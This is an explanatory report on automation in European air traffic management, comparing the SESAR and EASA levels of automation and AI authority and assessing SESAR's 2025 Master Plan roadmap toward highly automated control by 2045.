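# Human control and automation in European air traffic management: the SESAR levels, the limits on autonomy and the proof of safety

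## How air traffic is controlled in Europe and what it means to keep a human in the loop

Air traffic management (ATM) is the set of services that keep aircraft apart and traffic flowing, from planning traffic flows before departure to instructing pilots in the air. In Europe, people still make the decisions that safety depends on most directly. Controllers, each licensed for a particular piece of airspace, watch the traffic on a screen, judge which aircraft will come too close to one another and tell the pilots how to stay apart. SESAR (Single European Sky ATM Research), the European Union's programme for modernising this system, plans to pass that work to machines step by step until 2045.

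The pressure to automate comes from the limits of controllers' attention. A controller can follow only so many aircraft at once, so airspace often reaches its capacity well before it is physically full. Software that took over some of the decisions could raise that limit. But a wrong decision can kill hundreds of people, and anyone who gives decisions to a machine has to show beforehand that the change is safe. The usual safeguard against a machine's errors is a person who knows the traffic, but people know the traffic best when they direct it themselves.

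### One flight through a control centre

An airliner climbing out of Brussels enters the airspace of the Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre above 24,500 feet. The centre covers Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and part of Germany, and its airspace is divided into blocks called sectors, each handled by one controller or a small team. *Towards Human-Automation Teamwork in Shared En-Route Air Traffic Control* (de Rooij, Tisza and colleagues, 2022) describes the work there. It draws on earlier literature and on observations of two controllers for two hours each, so it gives only a rough picture of common practice. Two people share a sector. The executive controller talks to the pilots and keeps the aircraft apart, while the coordinating controller deals with the neighbouring sectors and prepares the traffic.

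Separation is the minimum distance that must remain between two aircraft. En route, it is usually 5 nautical miles (about 9 kilometres) sideways or 1,000 feet (about 300 metres) vertically. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) reports that NATS, the British service provider, teaches its trainees the same figures. Either distance is enough, so two airliners may cross at the same point on the map if they are 1,000 feet apart vertically. A conflict is a predicted loss of separation, so much of a controller's work is acting on forecasts.

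The executive controller starts looking for conflicts while the airliner is still in the previous sector, and controllers find and solve most of them when the pilot first calls on the radio. They compare aircraft in pairs, checking levels first, then directions, and speeds only if doubt remains. SKYbrary's *Conflict Detection*, an article in an online reference work on aviation safety, gives an example of two aircraft at the same level whose paths cross. The first is 100 nautical miles from the crossing point at 400 knots and will get there in 15 minutes. The second is 20 miles further back but 60 knots faster, so it gains a mile a minute. When the first aircraft reaches the crossing point, the gap is down to 5 miles and still shrinking, so the controller has to act.

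A climbing airliner is harder to judge than either of these. It passes through many levels, any of which may hold another flight, and its ground speed changes with height and wind. Airspace design also affects the difficulty. On fixed routes, conflicts recur at known crossings, and experienced controllers remember them. Where airlines are allowed to fly direct, there are generally fewer conflicts, but they can occur anywhere.

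Suppose the airliner's climb will take it too close to a flight already at cruising level. The controller may do nothing yet, because a conflict several minutes away can disappear as winds change or other aircraft receive new instructions. Busy controllers tend to act at once, because they would have to keep watching an unresolved conflict. Controllers mostly use routine solutions, such as stopping the climb at a level in between, offering a short cut or turning one aircraft behind the other. They rarely change speeds at these heights, because airliners there can fly only within a narrow range of speeds. As their workload rises, controllers look less for the most efficient solution, more often take the first satisfactory one and leave larger buffers.

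The controller gives the instruction by voice or, increasingly, as a text message over a data link. On the radio, the pilot reads it back, and the controller checks on the screen that the aircraft levels off or turns. EUROCONTROL (2017), the intergovernmental organisation that runs the Maastricht centre, describes this exchange as two loosely coupled loops in its guidelines on conflict alerts. In the ground loop, the controller observes, decides, instructs, hears the read-back and verifies. In the air loop, the crew receives the instruction, acknowledges it, sets up the aircraft and verifies in turn. Every step takes time, and the delays vary.

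Carvell and colleagues describe a fail-safe method that NATS teaches from the first course, in which controllers arrange traffic so that, as far as possible, the aircraft would stay apart even if no further instruction came. If a machine controls traffic this way, a person has some time to step in after it fails, but if its plan depends on a second instruction two minutes later, the failure may create a conflict.

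### What machines already do

Computers already gather most of the information. They turn radar and transponder signals into a track for each aircraft, link the track to the flight plan and show the cleared level beside the symbol. They also predict conflicts between flights. De Rooij and colleagues report that one tool at Maastricht projects any two flights the controller selects forward to the point where they will be closest. Another runs automatically and marks a pair in orange when it predicts a loss of separation within six minutes. Controllers can use the same logic to test a new level or heading before sending it, and the system flags choices that would be unsafe within two minutes.

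The short-term conflict alert backs up these tools. It flashes on the screen up to two minutes before a predicted loss of separation and identifies the aircraft, but the controller decides how to resolve the conflict. EUROCONTROL classes it as a safety net, which exists only to catch what people have missed, and not as a decision support tool, which may change how controllers work and help them handle more traffic. Providers should ignore the alert when they calculate how many flights a sector can take, because any traffic added on account of it would use up the safety margin it provides.

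Carvell and colleagues write that no system in operation anywhere automates the controller's decisions, which is true of control from the ground. The closest they found to an exception was ARGOS, a EUROCONTROL prototype not yet in operation. SKYbrary mentions a tactical tool that in some versions proposes a turn, so their other claim, that existing tools point out conflicts without suggesting what to do, is a little too strong.

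In the cockpit, the last resort against mid-air collision is TCAS, the traffic alert and collision avoidance system, which works independently of everything on the ground. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1332/2011* (2011) requires TCAS or its newer equivalent, ACAS Xa, on turbine-powered aeroplanes that weigh more than 5,700 kilograms at take-off or may carry more than 19 passengers. According to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), the equipment interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and works out their range, height and rate of closure. The alerts depend on the time left before the closest approach, which is roughly range divided by closing speed, so a fast intruder triggers them from further away than a slow one. Some 20 to 48 seconds before the closest approach, the crew hears a traffic advisory, which is only a warning. At 15 to 35 seconds, a resolution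 advisory may follow, with an instruction to climb, descend or level off. If both aircraft carry the system, their units exchange messages so that the two manoeuvres are compatible.

Pilots respond to a TCAS resolution advisory without asking the controller first. They disconnect the autopilot and should begin the manoeuvre within five seconds, although on many newer Airbus aircraft the autopilot can fly it while the crew monitors. Pilots must follow the advisory even against a controller's instruction, unless that would endanger the aircraft. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* retains this European rule in its British version. Once the crew reports the advisory, the controller must not try to alter the aircraft's path. If the manoeuvre takes the aircraft off its clearance, the controller is no longer responsible for separating the aircraft involved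 until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. After a Tupolev airliner and a DHL Boeing 757 collided over southern Germany in July 2002, FlightGlobal reported that states had been giving their pilots differing advice on what to do when a controller's instruction conflicted with a TCAS advisory.

So software whose decisions outrank a controller's is already in daily use, but it is a narrow precedent. TCAS advisories come in the last seconds, concern only vertical movement, and are meant to avoid the other aircraft, not to restore the separation of 5 miles or 1,000 feet. Controllers may not count on the equipment when they separate traffic. Because TCAS works independently of them, they may not know about an advisory until the crew reports it, and may issue an instruction that contradicts it. Some states now send advisories to the controller's screen automatically, with a delay of up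 to several seconds. EUROCONTROL acknowledges that pilots do not always comply with advisories.

### Who decides what

The EU launched the Single European Sky initiative in 2004 to make air traffic management safer, cheaper and cleaner. SESAR is its technology programme. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, a partnership of public bodies and companies, runs the research. The European ATM Master Plan, currently in its 2025 edition, is the official roadmap. The SESAR Deployment Manager, a separate consortium of EUROCONTROL, service providers, airports and airlines, coordinates the introduction of finished solutions where EU law requires a common project.

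States and industry endorse the Master Plan through the Joint Undertaking's governing board, and the Joint Undertaking says this endorsement signals their commitment. The plan affects practice because it aims to align its ten deployment objectives for 2025 to 2035 with service providers' investment plans, but it does not by itself authorise anyone to put a system into operation.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) drafts the safety rules that determine which systems are permitted, and the European Commission adopts them. To admit ACAS Xa, for example, EASA prepared the text with the US Federal Aviation Administration and experts from EUROCONTROL, and the European Commission (2025) adopted it as a regulation binding in all member states. EUROCONTROL has a wider membership than the EU and contributes expertise, but its guidelines are advisory. National service providers, such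 as DFS in Germany or DSNA in France, employ most of the controllers, choose and operate the systems, and are responsible for the service. National authorities supervise these providers. A plan for more automation therefore needs money from the providers, EU rules, approval from the national authority and, in practice, controllers willing to work with it.

### What the "loop" is

Everyone in this debate wants to keep people involved, but "human in the loop" can describe very different arrangements in a control room. Suppose software has found a conflict six minutes ahead and worked out a turn that solves it.

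In the strict sense, a human is in the loop if nothing happens until the controller accepts the turn or chooses something else. De Rooij and colleagues call this management by consent. If the controller is distracted, the conflict goes unsolved. Under supervision, the machine decides and acts while the controller watches and can overrule it. In one form of supervision, management by exception, the machine sends the turn to the aircraft unless the controller rejects it within a set time, so a distracted controller may let a wrong solution through. In a third arrangement, the machine handles its share of the traffic alone and hands back control only when it fails or meets conditions outside its approval. Until then, the controller may not have looked at the two aircraft at all. Even at an ordinary change of shift, a colleague who knows the traffic briefs the incoming controller for one or two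 minutes, which is about as long as the short-term conflict alert leaves for dealing with the whole problem.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, trace the expression "human in the loop" to control engineering. They cite a diagram by the engineer Thomas Sheridan and colleagues, which they think may be among the earliest of its kind. It shows a machine in which signals run from sensors to a controller and commands run back to the actuators, with a longer circuit that includes a human operator, who is therefore literally in a loop. Wilson and colleagues argue that the decision systems now on sale have no such return path and that the phrase mostly serves to reassure. They call this "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. They also distinguish a control loop, in which a person's action changes the outcome, from an information loop, in which the person is only kept informed.

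Only half of this criticism applies to air traffic control. The work is a loop in Sheridan's sense, and EUROCONTROL's own diagrams show it as one, because the controller's instruction changes the aircraft's path, the radar shows the change and the controller responds. But the phrase can stay the same while the person's part in the loop shrinks, as already happens with TCAS. During an advisory, a pilot who flies the manoeuvre by hand is in the control loop, while an Airbus crew that lets the autopilot fly it is supervising. The controller, who hears "TCAS RA" on the radio and may only acknowledge it, has information but no control.

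*Humanwashing* is an argument about language and contains no field study. It cites a review of more than a hundred studies in which people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, with the losses in decision tasks, but that review covers decisions in general, not control rooms. For any system that combines people and AI, *Humanwashing* asks what the person can see, when they can intervene and whether the intervention has any effect. These questions apply easily to air traffic control, where one might also ask how many seconds the controller has to object and what the aircraft will do if nobody does. The SESAR and EASA automation scales answer some of these questions by specifying, for each level, which tasks the machine performs and who has the final say.

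## The scales of automation used by SESAR and EASA

SESAR and EASA each use a numbered scale to describe how people and machines share work. The SESAR scale runs from 0 to 4 and covers air traffic management. The EASA scale runs from 1A to 3B, with a level 0 added recently, and covers AI in every branch of aviation. EASA uses it to help decide how much evidence an applicant must supply. The level numbers are not equivalent across the two scales. SESAR level 3 corresponds to EASA AI level 2B, and the scales define level 0 differently.

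### From Sheridan's ten levels to SESAR's first taxonomy

Both scales go back to the engineer Thomas Sheridan. In 1978, while studying the remote control of undersea vehicles, Sheridan and William Verplank published a list of ten levels of automation. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 2 the computer offers all the options, at level 3 a few of them, and at level 4 a single recommendation. At level 5 it carries out the recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a set time. From level 7 upwards the computer acts without asking. It always reports its actions at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the person altogether. *The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation* (2023), a study of smart homes, still cites a ten-level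 model of Sheridan's as one of two in common use.

Sheridan's list of levels mainly ranks decisions, so it has no good place for a radar display or a conflict predictor, which do a lot of work without deciding anything. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens therefore split the work into four functions. Acquiring information means sensing and recording data. Analysing it includes drawing inferences, such as where an aircraft will be in six minutes. Deciding means choosing among alternatives, and acting means carrying out the choice. A machine can be highly automated in one function and have a low level of automation in another. EASA builds on this model in its concept paper of March 2024.

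The split is useful because it shows differences that a single number would not. For example, TCAS, the cockpit collision avoidance system, always performs the first three functions, but either the pilot or the autopilot may perform the fourth.

SESAR adopted the four functions in a taxonomy that Luca Save and Beatrice Feuerberg presented in 2012. It has five levels for acquiring information, five for analysing it, six for deciding and eight for acting. Its developers combined theory with an analysis of 26 examples of automation on the ground and in aircraft. The SESAR Joint Undertaking explained in the final report of the project behind it that the taxonomy had to account for the different cognitive functions a machine might take over. Separately from the level of automation, the project also recorded its context, task and maturity, and the type of cooperation between person and system.

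### The 2020 scale and the right to start an action

Twenty-four levels in four columns suit the analysis of a particular tool better than a roadmap for a continent. In the 2020 edition of the Master Plan, and in its automation roadmap of the same period, SESAR used a single ladder with six steps:

- Level 0, low automation: the machine helps to gather and analyse information.
- Level 1, decision support: it also helps to select actions for some tasks.
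- Level 2, task execution support: it also helps to carry out actions for some tasks.
- Level 3, conditional automation: it supports all four functions for most tasks.
- Level 4, high automation: it supports them for all tasks.
- Level 5, full automation: it performs every task in all conditions, and there is no human operator.

The most important change on this scale came between levels 2 and 3. Up to level 2, the human was "in the loop" in the strict sense, because only a human could start an action, even if the machine then carried it out. At level 3 the machine could start actions for some tasks, and at level 4 for most tasks.

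The ladder closely resembled the scale for cars published by the engineering society SAE, which also has six levels from 0 to 5, but the shared terms can mislead. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025), a paper on systems that people and machines control together, summarises the car scale. Under partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises continuously. Under conditional automation, the car does all the driving within defined scenarios and returns control when the human has to intervene. SESAR now uses "conditional automation" for its level 3, where the controller supervises throughout, so the controller's role is roughly that of the driver in a partly automated car. Conditional automation in cars is closer to SESAR level 4.

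### The 2025 scale and its human roles

The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *European ATM Master Plan* (2025) has five levels, from 0 to 4. It no longer includes Level 5, which described a control room without an operator. Its table again has a column for each of the four functions, under the names perception, analysis, decision and execution. Two further columns show the authority left to the human operator and the matching EASA AI level, which applies only where a system uses AI to reach the SESAR level.

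| SESAR level | What the machine does | What the controller does | Controller's authority | EASA AI level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, low automation | Gathers, exchanges and analyses information | Takes and implements all decisions; no named role | Full | 1A |
| 1, decision support | Shows several options or the whole range of workable solutions | *Enhanced decision-maker*: chooses and implements | Full | 1B |
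| 2, resolution support | Proposes the solution it ranks best and implements what the controller decides | *Director*: approves, improves or replaces the proposal | Full | 2A |
| 3, conditional automation | Selects a solution and implements it | *Supervisor*: chooses which tasks or aircraft the machine handles, watches it and can overrule it | Partial | 2B |
| 4, confined automation | Takes all decisions and acts silently within a predefined scope | *Safeguarder*: takes up supervision when the machine reaches the edge of that scope | Limited | 3A |

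The old distinction between human and machine initiative still falls between levels 2 and 3, but the wording of level 2 makes it slightly less clear. At level 2, the machine implements an approved solution "when due and if safe". The traffic may change between the controller's approval and the instruction to the pilot. If the machine then assesses the instruction as unsafe, it presumably withholds it. This may be a sensible precaution, but it lets the machine stop a decision over which the controller supposedly has full authority. The definition does not specify whether the controller may have the instruction sent anyway.

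Sheridan separated a machine that allows time for a veto from one that acts and reports afterwards. SESAR level 3 covers both, since it requires only that the controller can override or improve decisions. The difference matters because a controller can still stop a turn that appears on the screen thirty seconds before transmission, but can only correct a turn the pilot has already begun by issuing another instruction.

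The Master Plan describes level 4 in two ways that do not quite agree. In its table of levels, the system acts silently and alerts the controller to supervise only when it is outside its scope. In the description of the safeguarder, which the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Automation roadmap* repeats online, the system works autonomously "under the supervision of the human" and suggests a return to level 3 or lower when it is *at risk* of leaving its scope. It is therefore unclear whether the controller supervises before the alert, and whether the alert comes before or after the system leaves its scope. These details largely determine how much time and knowledge the controller has for a takeover. According to the table, any human intervention moves the operation back to level 3, so a controller cannot correct a single turn and then leave the system unsupervised.

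### EASA's AI levels

EASA's scale turns on authority, which the agency defines as the ability to make decisions without needing the other party's approval. In the concept paper of March 2024, EASA distinguishes six levels:

- **1A, human augmentation.** The AI supports the gathering or analysis of information. Predicting where a flight will be falls here, as long as the prediction does not include advice on what to do.
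- **1B, human assistance.** The AI supports the choice between courses of action. It may show only some of the alternatives, or a single suggestion for the person to accept or amend.
- **2A, cooperation.** The AI carries out actions under the person's direction. The person can cross-check every decision, intervene in every action, and keeps full authority.
- **2B, collaboration.** The AI takes some decisions and carries them out with relative independence. The person monitors it, can still intervene in every action, and has partial authority.
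- **3A, safeguarded advanced automation.** The AI decides and acts. The person can override it where safety or security requires, upon an alert, and so has limited authority.
- **3B, non-supervised advanced automation.** No end user takes part in the operation, so nobody can override the AI while it runs.

EASA distinguishes cooperation from collaboration. In cooperation, the AI helps a person reach that person's goal, and a fixed pattern determines who does which tasks. In collaboration, the person and the AI share a goal and a picture of the situation, and can redistribute tasks as they work. EASA gives the example of a descent in which the AI controls speed, including the throttles and airbrakes, while the pilot controls attitude and trim. A task may pass from one to the other, but only one of them is responsible for it at a time. EASA acknowledges that an AI system has a representation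 of the situation but no awareness of it, and keeps the phrase "shared situation awareness" for ease of reading.

An applicant must classify the whole AI system by the highest level it can reach, and choose the higher level when in doubt. This classification stays the same even if the system performs simpler tasks most of the time. EASA notes that its scale therefore differs from a scale of automation, on which the level may change during an operation or after a fault. For example, if a SESAR level 4 system that uses AI reverts to level 3 in a thunderstorm, its EASA level remains 3A.

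### Where the two scales match, and how many levels EASA has

The Master Plan's mapping between the two scales follows the authority column, where the human has full authority at 1A, 1B and 2A, partial authority at 2B and limited authority at 3A. EASA's 3B has no SESAR counterpart because SESAR's scale stops at a level where a person is still available. EASA needs the extra step partly because it also regulates drones and other operations outside air traffic control.

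The two scales match less closely in the details. For 2A, EASA gives the example of a landing system that decides at the last moment whether to land or go around, while the pilot watches and can overrule it. In a control room, a machine that decides under a person's watch would be at SESAR level 3, which the Master Plan pairs with 2B. A machine could also meet the definition of SESAR level 3 by transmitting turns it has chosen and accepting corrections, without the negotiation and shared understanding of the situation that EASA expects of a collaborator. The SESAR scale has no obvious place for a tool that recommends one turn but leaves the controller to transmit it, because level 1 calls for several options or a range of solutions, and at level 2 the machine does the transmitting. Such a tool is plainly 1B on EASA's scale.

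Some automation falls outside EASA's scale. The Joint Undertaking expects simple tasks to reach high levels of automation without AI, so a conventional program that separates a few predictable flights by fixed rules could be at SESAR level 4 but have no EASA AI level. Other safety rules would still apply to it.

The two organisations also count the AI levels in EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) differently. The Joint Undertaking writes in the Master Plan that the roadmap defines six levels, counting the subdivisions from 1A to 3B. EASA (2026), in a September paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, attributes four broad levels to the same roadmap, numbered 0 to 3. Level 0 does not appear in EASA's classification of March 2024.

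EASA has changed its scale with almost every round of guidance. An older EASA table, reproduced in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Systems for Safety Critical Applications in Aerospace* (2024), shows level 2 undivided. EASA split it into 2A and 2B when it developed guidance on human–AI teams. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which explores level 3 for the first time, with the human either remotely present or absent. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the draft's opening chapters, this issue also adds a level 0 below the existing levels. If level 0 stays undivided, the scale now has seven steps, counting each sublevel separately.

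EASA reserves level 0 for AI that gathers and analyses information but has no direct contact with an end user and no link to decisions. Software that filters sensor data in the background would qualify. A conflict predictor that marks two aircraft on a controller's screen would be at level 1A on EASA's scale, although it is at level 0 on the SESAR scale. The Master Plan predates EASA's level 0, so its correspondence table has no entry for it.

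### Two crossing aircraft at five levels

Two airliners are cruising at 35,000 feet on tracks that cross at right angles. If neither changes course, they will pass 3 nautical miles apart in six minutes, 2 nautical miles less than the minimum separation. A turn of ten degrees would take the second aircraft safely behind the first.

At SESAR level 0, the computer tracks flights, predicts when two will conflict and marks the pair on the screen. The controller checks the prediction, works out a turn and gives the instruction by radio or text message. The computer and the controller share the task of detection, but the controller alone decides and acts. The controller is responsible for the instruction and the service provider for the service, as they are today.

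At level 1, the screen also shows which headings and flight levels would keep the aircraft apart, or offers a choice between turning the second aircraft, turning the first, and moving one of them to another flight level. The controller chooses an instruction and sends it. The controller remains responsible, although the software now influences the choice. A controller in a hurry may not consider a good solution that the software left out.

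At level 2, the machine proposes the ten-degree turn alone. The controller can accept it, change it to fifteen degrees, or descend one of the aircraft instead. The machine then sends the message to the cockpit at the right moment. The controller is still responsible for the result, even when they accept a proposal with a quick click at a busy time.

At level 3, the controller has assigned both flights to the machine, which detects the conflict, selects the turn and transmits it. The controller watches and overrules the turn if they have information the machine lacks, for example that the second crew has just asked by radio to avoid a storm on that side. EASA holds that the end user remains accountable throughout AI level 2, so the controller answers for a decision the machine took. The definitions do not settle who has to solve the conflict if the controller has assigned only one of the two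 aircraft to the machine.

At level 4, the machine does all of this without alerting the controller, who may be occupied with other traffic and never learn that there was a conflict. If the storm grows until the flights no longer fit the predefined scope, the machine alerts the controller, who begins to supervise at level 3, perhaps after four of the six minutes have passed. It is not settled who is responsible for a wrong turn made before the alert. The Joint Undertaking writes that humans and automation will "share responsibility" for safety, but a machine cannot lose a licence or be taken to court. EASA acknowledged in 2024 that giving full authority to an AI system would require reconsidering accountability, and in September 2026 it still listed responsibility under advanced automation among the questions for authorities to ask applicants.

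### What a level does and does not measure

The example applies every level to one task, keeping two aircraft apart. A real control room has many tasks at different levels of automation. At Maastricht today, the automatic conflict display is a level 0 function, while the tool that flags unsafe headings before the controller sends them comes close to level 1. Under the Master Plan, a controller could have the machine handle some flights at level 3 and direct the rest personally. The Joint Undertaking nevertheless assigns a single level to European air traffic management as a whole at its 2030 and 2035 milestones. That level can only describe the most advanced tasks or the most common ones, and the plan does not specify which.

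A single tool's level depends on how broadly the task is defined. Suppose a controller approves a turn and the software encodes, addresses and transmits the message. The software is at level 2 if the task is "separate these aircraft", but it looks like level 4 if the task is "transmit this message", because it does all of that unaided. EASA tells applicants to classify the high-level task in which the person and the AI interact, because dividing the work into small functions can produce too high a level. The SESAR scale would benefit from a similar rule.

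The levels also combine properties that can vary independently. Authority determines whether the machine may act without consent, competence is how well it finds and solves conflicts, and scope is the range of traffic and conditions in which it may work. The main change between SESAR levels 2 and 3 is in authority. The machine decides and acts at both levels 3 and 4, which differ in how closely a person monitors it and in the limits on the operation. Competence is not measured separately. The term "optimal solution" at levels 2 and 3 presupposes it, but a machine that chose poor turns would still be at level 3 if it sent them itself.

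For this reason, a higher level need not mean that the machine does more of the work. One system might separate three predictable overflights at night at level 4, while another proposes solutions for every conflict in a crowded sector at level 2. The second system has less freedom but a wider scope, and it probably needs greater competence. SESAR's project of about 2012 described automation more fully by recording the task, context and maturity beside the level. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* defines each level more exactly, by the set of actions the automation can control. For air traffic, a controller would learn more from such a list, which might allow a machine to change headings by up to twenty degrees but not to change flight levels, than from the number 3.

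The levels also do not rank systems by safety. EASA assesses how serious a failure would be separately from the AI level, and sets an assurance level accordingly. A level 0 tool can contribute to a collision if it shows an aircraft in the wrong position and the controller believes it. The same error at level 4 might go unnoticed for longer, since nobody has a reason to look. But a controller with too many aircraft may overlook a conflict that a machine at level 3 would have solved in time. EASA warns that people may trust a system's outputs too much or too little, and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. A low level therefore does not guarantee safety. A controller who accepts nearly every proposal at level 2 formally has full authority, but may catch fewer errors than an attentive supervisor at level 3.

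## The programme's case: automate by steps and make people and machines a team

SESAR's levels describe ways of dividing work, but the programme also uses them as a timetable. In the 2025 Master Plan, the SESAR Joint Undertaking aims to bring European air traffic management to level 2 by 2035 and, for certain phases of flight, to level 4 by 2045. Its reasons are scattered over several chapters. Put in order, they make roughly this argument:

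1. Traffic is growing and becoming more varied, and the present system already cannot carry it without delays.
2. People are part of the limit, because today's airspace is laid out to keep the traffic simple enough for controllers.
3. Machines can take over routine work, and can adjust every flight path more often and more precisely than people can.
4. Some situations will remain too complex for machines, and those still need people.
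5. Machines should therefore take over the routine work in steps, while people concentrate on the complex situations and team up with the machines.

### Growing traffic in airspace drawn for people

The evidence is strongest on congestion. In 2023, European airspace handled 10.1 million flights, with an average delay of 1.82 minutes per flight. The SESAR Joint Undertaking estimates that the network could have handled only 8.5 million flights while keeping en-route delay to half a minute per flight. By that standard, traffic exceeded capacity by almost a fifth. Russia's war against Ukraine has also reduced the airspace available to civil aviation by about 20%.

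The forecasts are less reliable. The Joint Undertaking expects traffic to grow by around 5% a year until 2030 and to reach about 16 million flights a year by 2050, 57% more than in 2023. At 5% a year, traffic would rise from 10.1 million flights in 2023 to about 14 million in 2030, leaving growth of little more than half a per cent a year for the next two decades. One of the two forecasts is probably wrong. It matters which one, because growth of 5% a year implies an emergency, while 16 million flights by 2050 implies a slow build-up.

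Drones, air taxis and high-altitude aircraft will also share airspace with airliners. The Joint Undertaking expects electric and hydrogen aircraft from 2035. These will probably carry fewer passengers than today's airliners, so moving the same number of people will take more flights.

The Joint Undertaking says little about human limits. It writes that today's airspace configuration is "designed to minimise complexity for human operators" and that it will in future change in near real time. Providers would then move sector boundaries to follow traffic and military needs. They could do some of this without giving any separation decisions to a machine. One of the plan's deployment objectives for 2035 is a more flexible airspace layout, adjusted to demand and coordinated across borders, at a time when controllers would still approve every solution. But if full reconfiguration means that the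 airspace no longer has to be simple enough for a controller, anyone who takes over from the machine will have to manage traffic that was not arranged with a person in mind.

The claim that machines can do the work is largely a forecast. The Joint Undertaking bases its estimates of the benefits by 2035 on validation exercises and a network assessment, and its estimates for the final phase on expert judgement. Relying on expert judgement is reasonable for systems that do not yet exist, but it means the evidence for level 4 is much weaker than the evidence for level 2.

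### From level 0 to level 4 in twenty years

The SESAR Joint Undertaking sets three milestones for automation:

| Year | SESAR level | What should be in place |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0 | Some machine learning in flow planning, control and airport processes; good progress on new platforms designed for level 2 and above |
| 2035 | 2 | Speech recognition, attention guidance, user profiles, new sector teams, and better prediction and resolution of conflicts |
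| 2045 | 4 for certain phases of flight, lower outside the predefined scope | New platforms built for human–machine teaming; machines exchange most routine messages directly |

The programme starts from a low level of automation. In 2025, controllers still gave most instructions by voice. They could send simple en-route instructions over the data link, but pilots could not load these directly into the aircraft's systems. Machine learning played only a small part, in processes that were not critical to safety.

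The roadmap's chart includes levels 1 and 3 but gives no milestone year for either. This hardly matters for level 1, but it matters more for level 3, where controllers would begin to supervise automated decisions. A level 3 milestone would give Europe a chance to see how supervision works in practice before reducing it.

The roadmap also does not specify the "certain phases of flight", but the plan's research priorities give some idea of the ambition. The SESAR Joint Undertaking wants highly automated environments for cruise, climb and descent in en-route and terminal airspace, and for taxiing and take-off and landing clearances at airports. These cover almost an entire flight, although research into a phase does not commit anyone to automating it fully.

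### The tools for 2035

Several of the tools for 2035 relieve the controller of small chores. Automatic speech recognition turns spoken instructions into data, which can save the controller from entering a new flight level by hand after giving it over the radio. Attention guidance directs the controller's eye to what needs attention on the screen. A user profile system adapts the workstation to each controller.

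Better trajectory prediction helps with climbing airliners, the hardest case in ordinary control work. An aircraft's flight computer already calculates the aircraft's expected path. Under the plan, the aircraft will send this path, called the extended projected profile, to the ground, where software will combine it with detailed wind models. The control centre can then predict more accurately how fast the aircraft will climb, so it can find conflicts earlier. The data link will also carry more complex instructions, such as a change of both route and level in one message.

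In the new sector teams, one planning controller would work with two executive controllers. Today each executive controller usually has their own planner, so two sectors would need three people instead of four. The SESAR Joint Undertaking proposes this only for specific airspace configurations. This staffing arrangement presumably depends on the other tools relieving the planner of enough routine coordination.

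The measures on this list do not obviously amount to level 2, where the machine proposes the best solution and transmits it once the controller agrees. Speech recognition, user profiles and attention guidance neither propose nor transmit solutions, and assigning three controllers to two sectors is not automation. The claim to level 2 therefore depends on the enhanced conflict detection and resolution tools and the data link. If these tools only offer a choice of workable headings, Europe will have better equipment in 2035 but will be at level 1.

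For the last step, the Joint Undertaking describes a system in which machine learning would work alongside conventional algorithms to predict trajectories and to find and resolve conflicts, while rule-based AI would support complex decisions. Centres have typically replaced their core computer systems in major upgrades every 10 to 20 years. The plan would move them to separate services with standard interfaces, which should make these techniques easier to introduce because a provider could update one function without overhauling and recertifying the whole system.

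### Research runs ahead of deployment

The programme has developed new tools faster than control centres have adopted them. When the SESAR Joint Undertaking published the plan, it had completed 66% of the development work for the 2035 phase and expected to finish the rest by 2026. Providers were deploying only 8% of the solutions already available for that phase. Another 79% were going through standardisation or regulation, and no one had taken up the remaining 13%.

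Jan-Christoph Oetjen, a member of the European Parliament, describes the same weakness in the Joint Undertaking's own account of the plan's launch in Brussels in February 2025 (SESAR JU, 2025). He says "We are very good at developing solutions" but "not so good at putting them into service".

Past development times give a rough check on the 2045 date. According to the SESAR Joint Undertaking, new ideas have needed at least 7 to 10 years to become ready for deployment and at least 10 to 15 more to reach full deployment. At that pace, work that began in 2025 would be complete between 2042 and 2050 at the earliest. The Joint Undertaking wants to cut the first stage to an average of five years and the second to a maximum of ten, but acknowledges that the first target is a significant challenge. The 2045 date is possible even without the full acceleration, but only if level 4 is no harder to develop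 and approve than the simpler tools before it. That seems unlikely, because a level 4 system would be the first allowed to separate airliners without a controller watching.

### What teaming means when a phase is fully automated

The word "teaming" suggests a person and a machine working on the same traffic, each contributing what the other lacks. This describes levels 1 to 3 reasonably well, but the plan's end state less well. By 2045, the SESAR Joint Undertaking wants to fully automate operations in certain phases of flight, with the machine managing both "nominal and non-nominal" (normal and abnormal) situations. People would handle whatever is too complex for it.

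In the plan's vision chapter, the SESAR Joint Undertaking also writes that a resilient system will "empower humans to act flexibly especially in non-nominal situations". If the machine manages abnormal situations, it is not clear which ones remain for people. The two statements are compatible if the machine handles the abnormal events that its designers foresaw, perhaps an aircraft that loses its radio, and people handle the rest. But people would then have to deal, without warning, with the events that nobody planned for.

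In its roadmap, the SESAR Joint Undertaking sets the goal of developing automation until it can handle situations "as well as or better than when the human is involved", including all the deciding and acting. This test is sensible in that it compares the machine with the best available alternative and does not demand perfection. But the goal does not specify how to measure performance. A machine might match people on average delay and fuel use while doing worse in one rare kind of conflict. The test would also be easier to pass against a controller with today's equipment than against one with the level 2 tools of 2035, because the controller and those tools together may catch errors that either would miss alone.

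Once a machine passes the test for some class of traffic, the plan gives no reason to keep a person involved, except as a fallback. People keep the complex cases because machines cannot yet handle them, so people's share of the traffic shrinks as machines improve. Teaming then mostly means dividing flights between people and machines at a given stage of technology. That may be a good arrangement, but it is a weaker promise to controllers than the word "teaming" implies.

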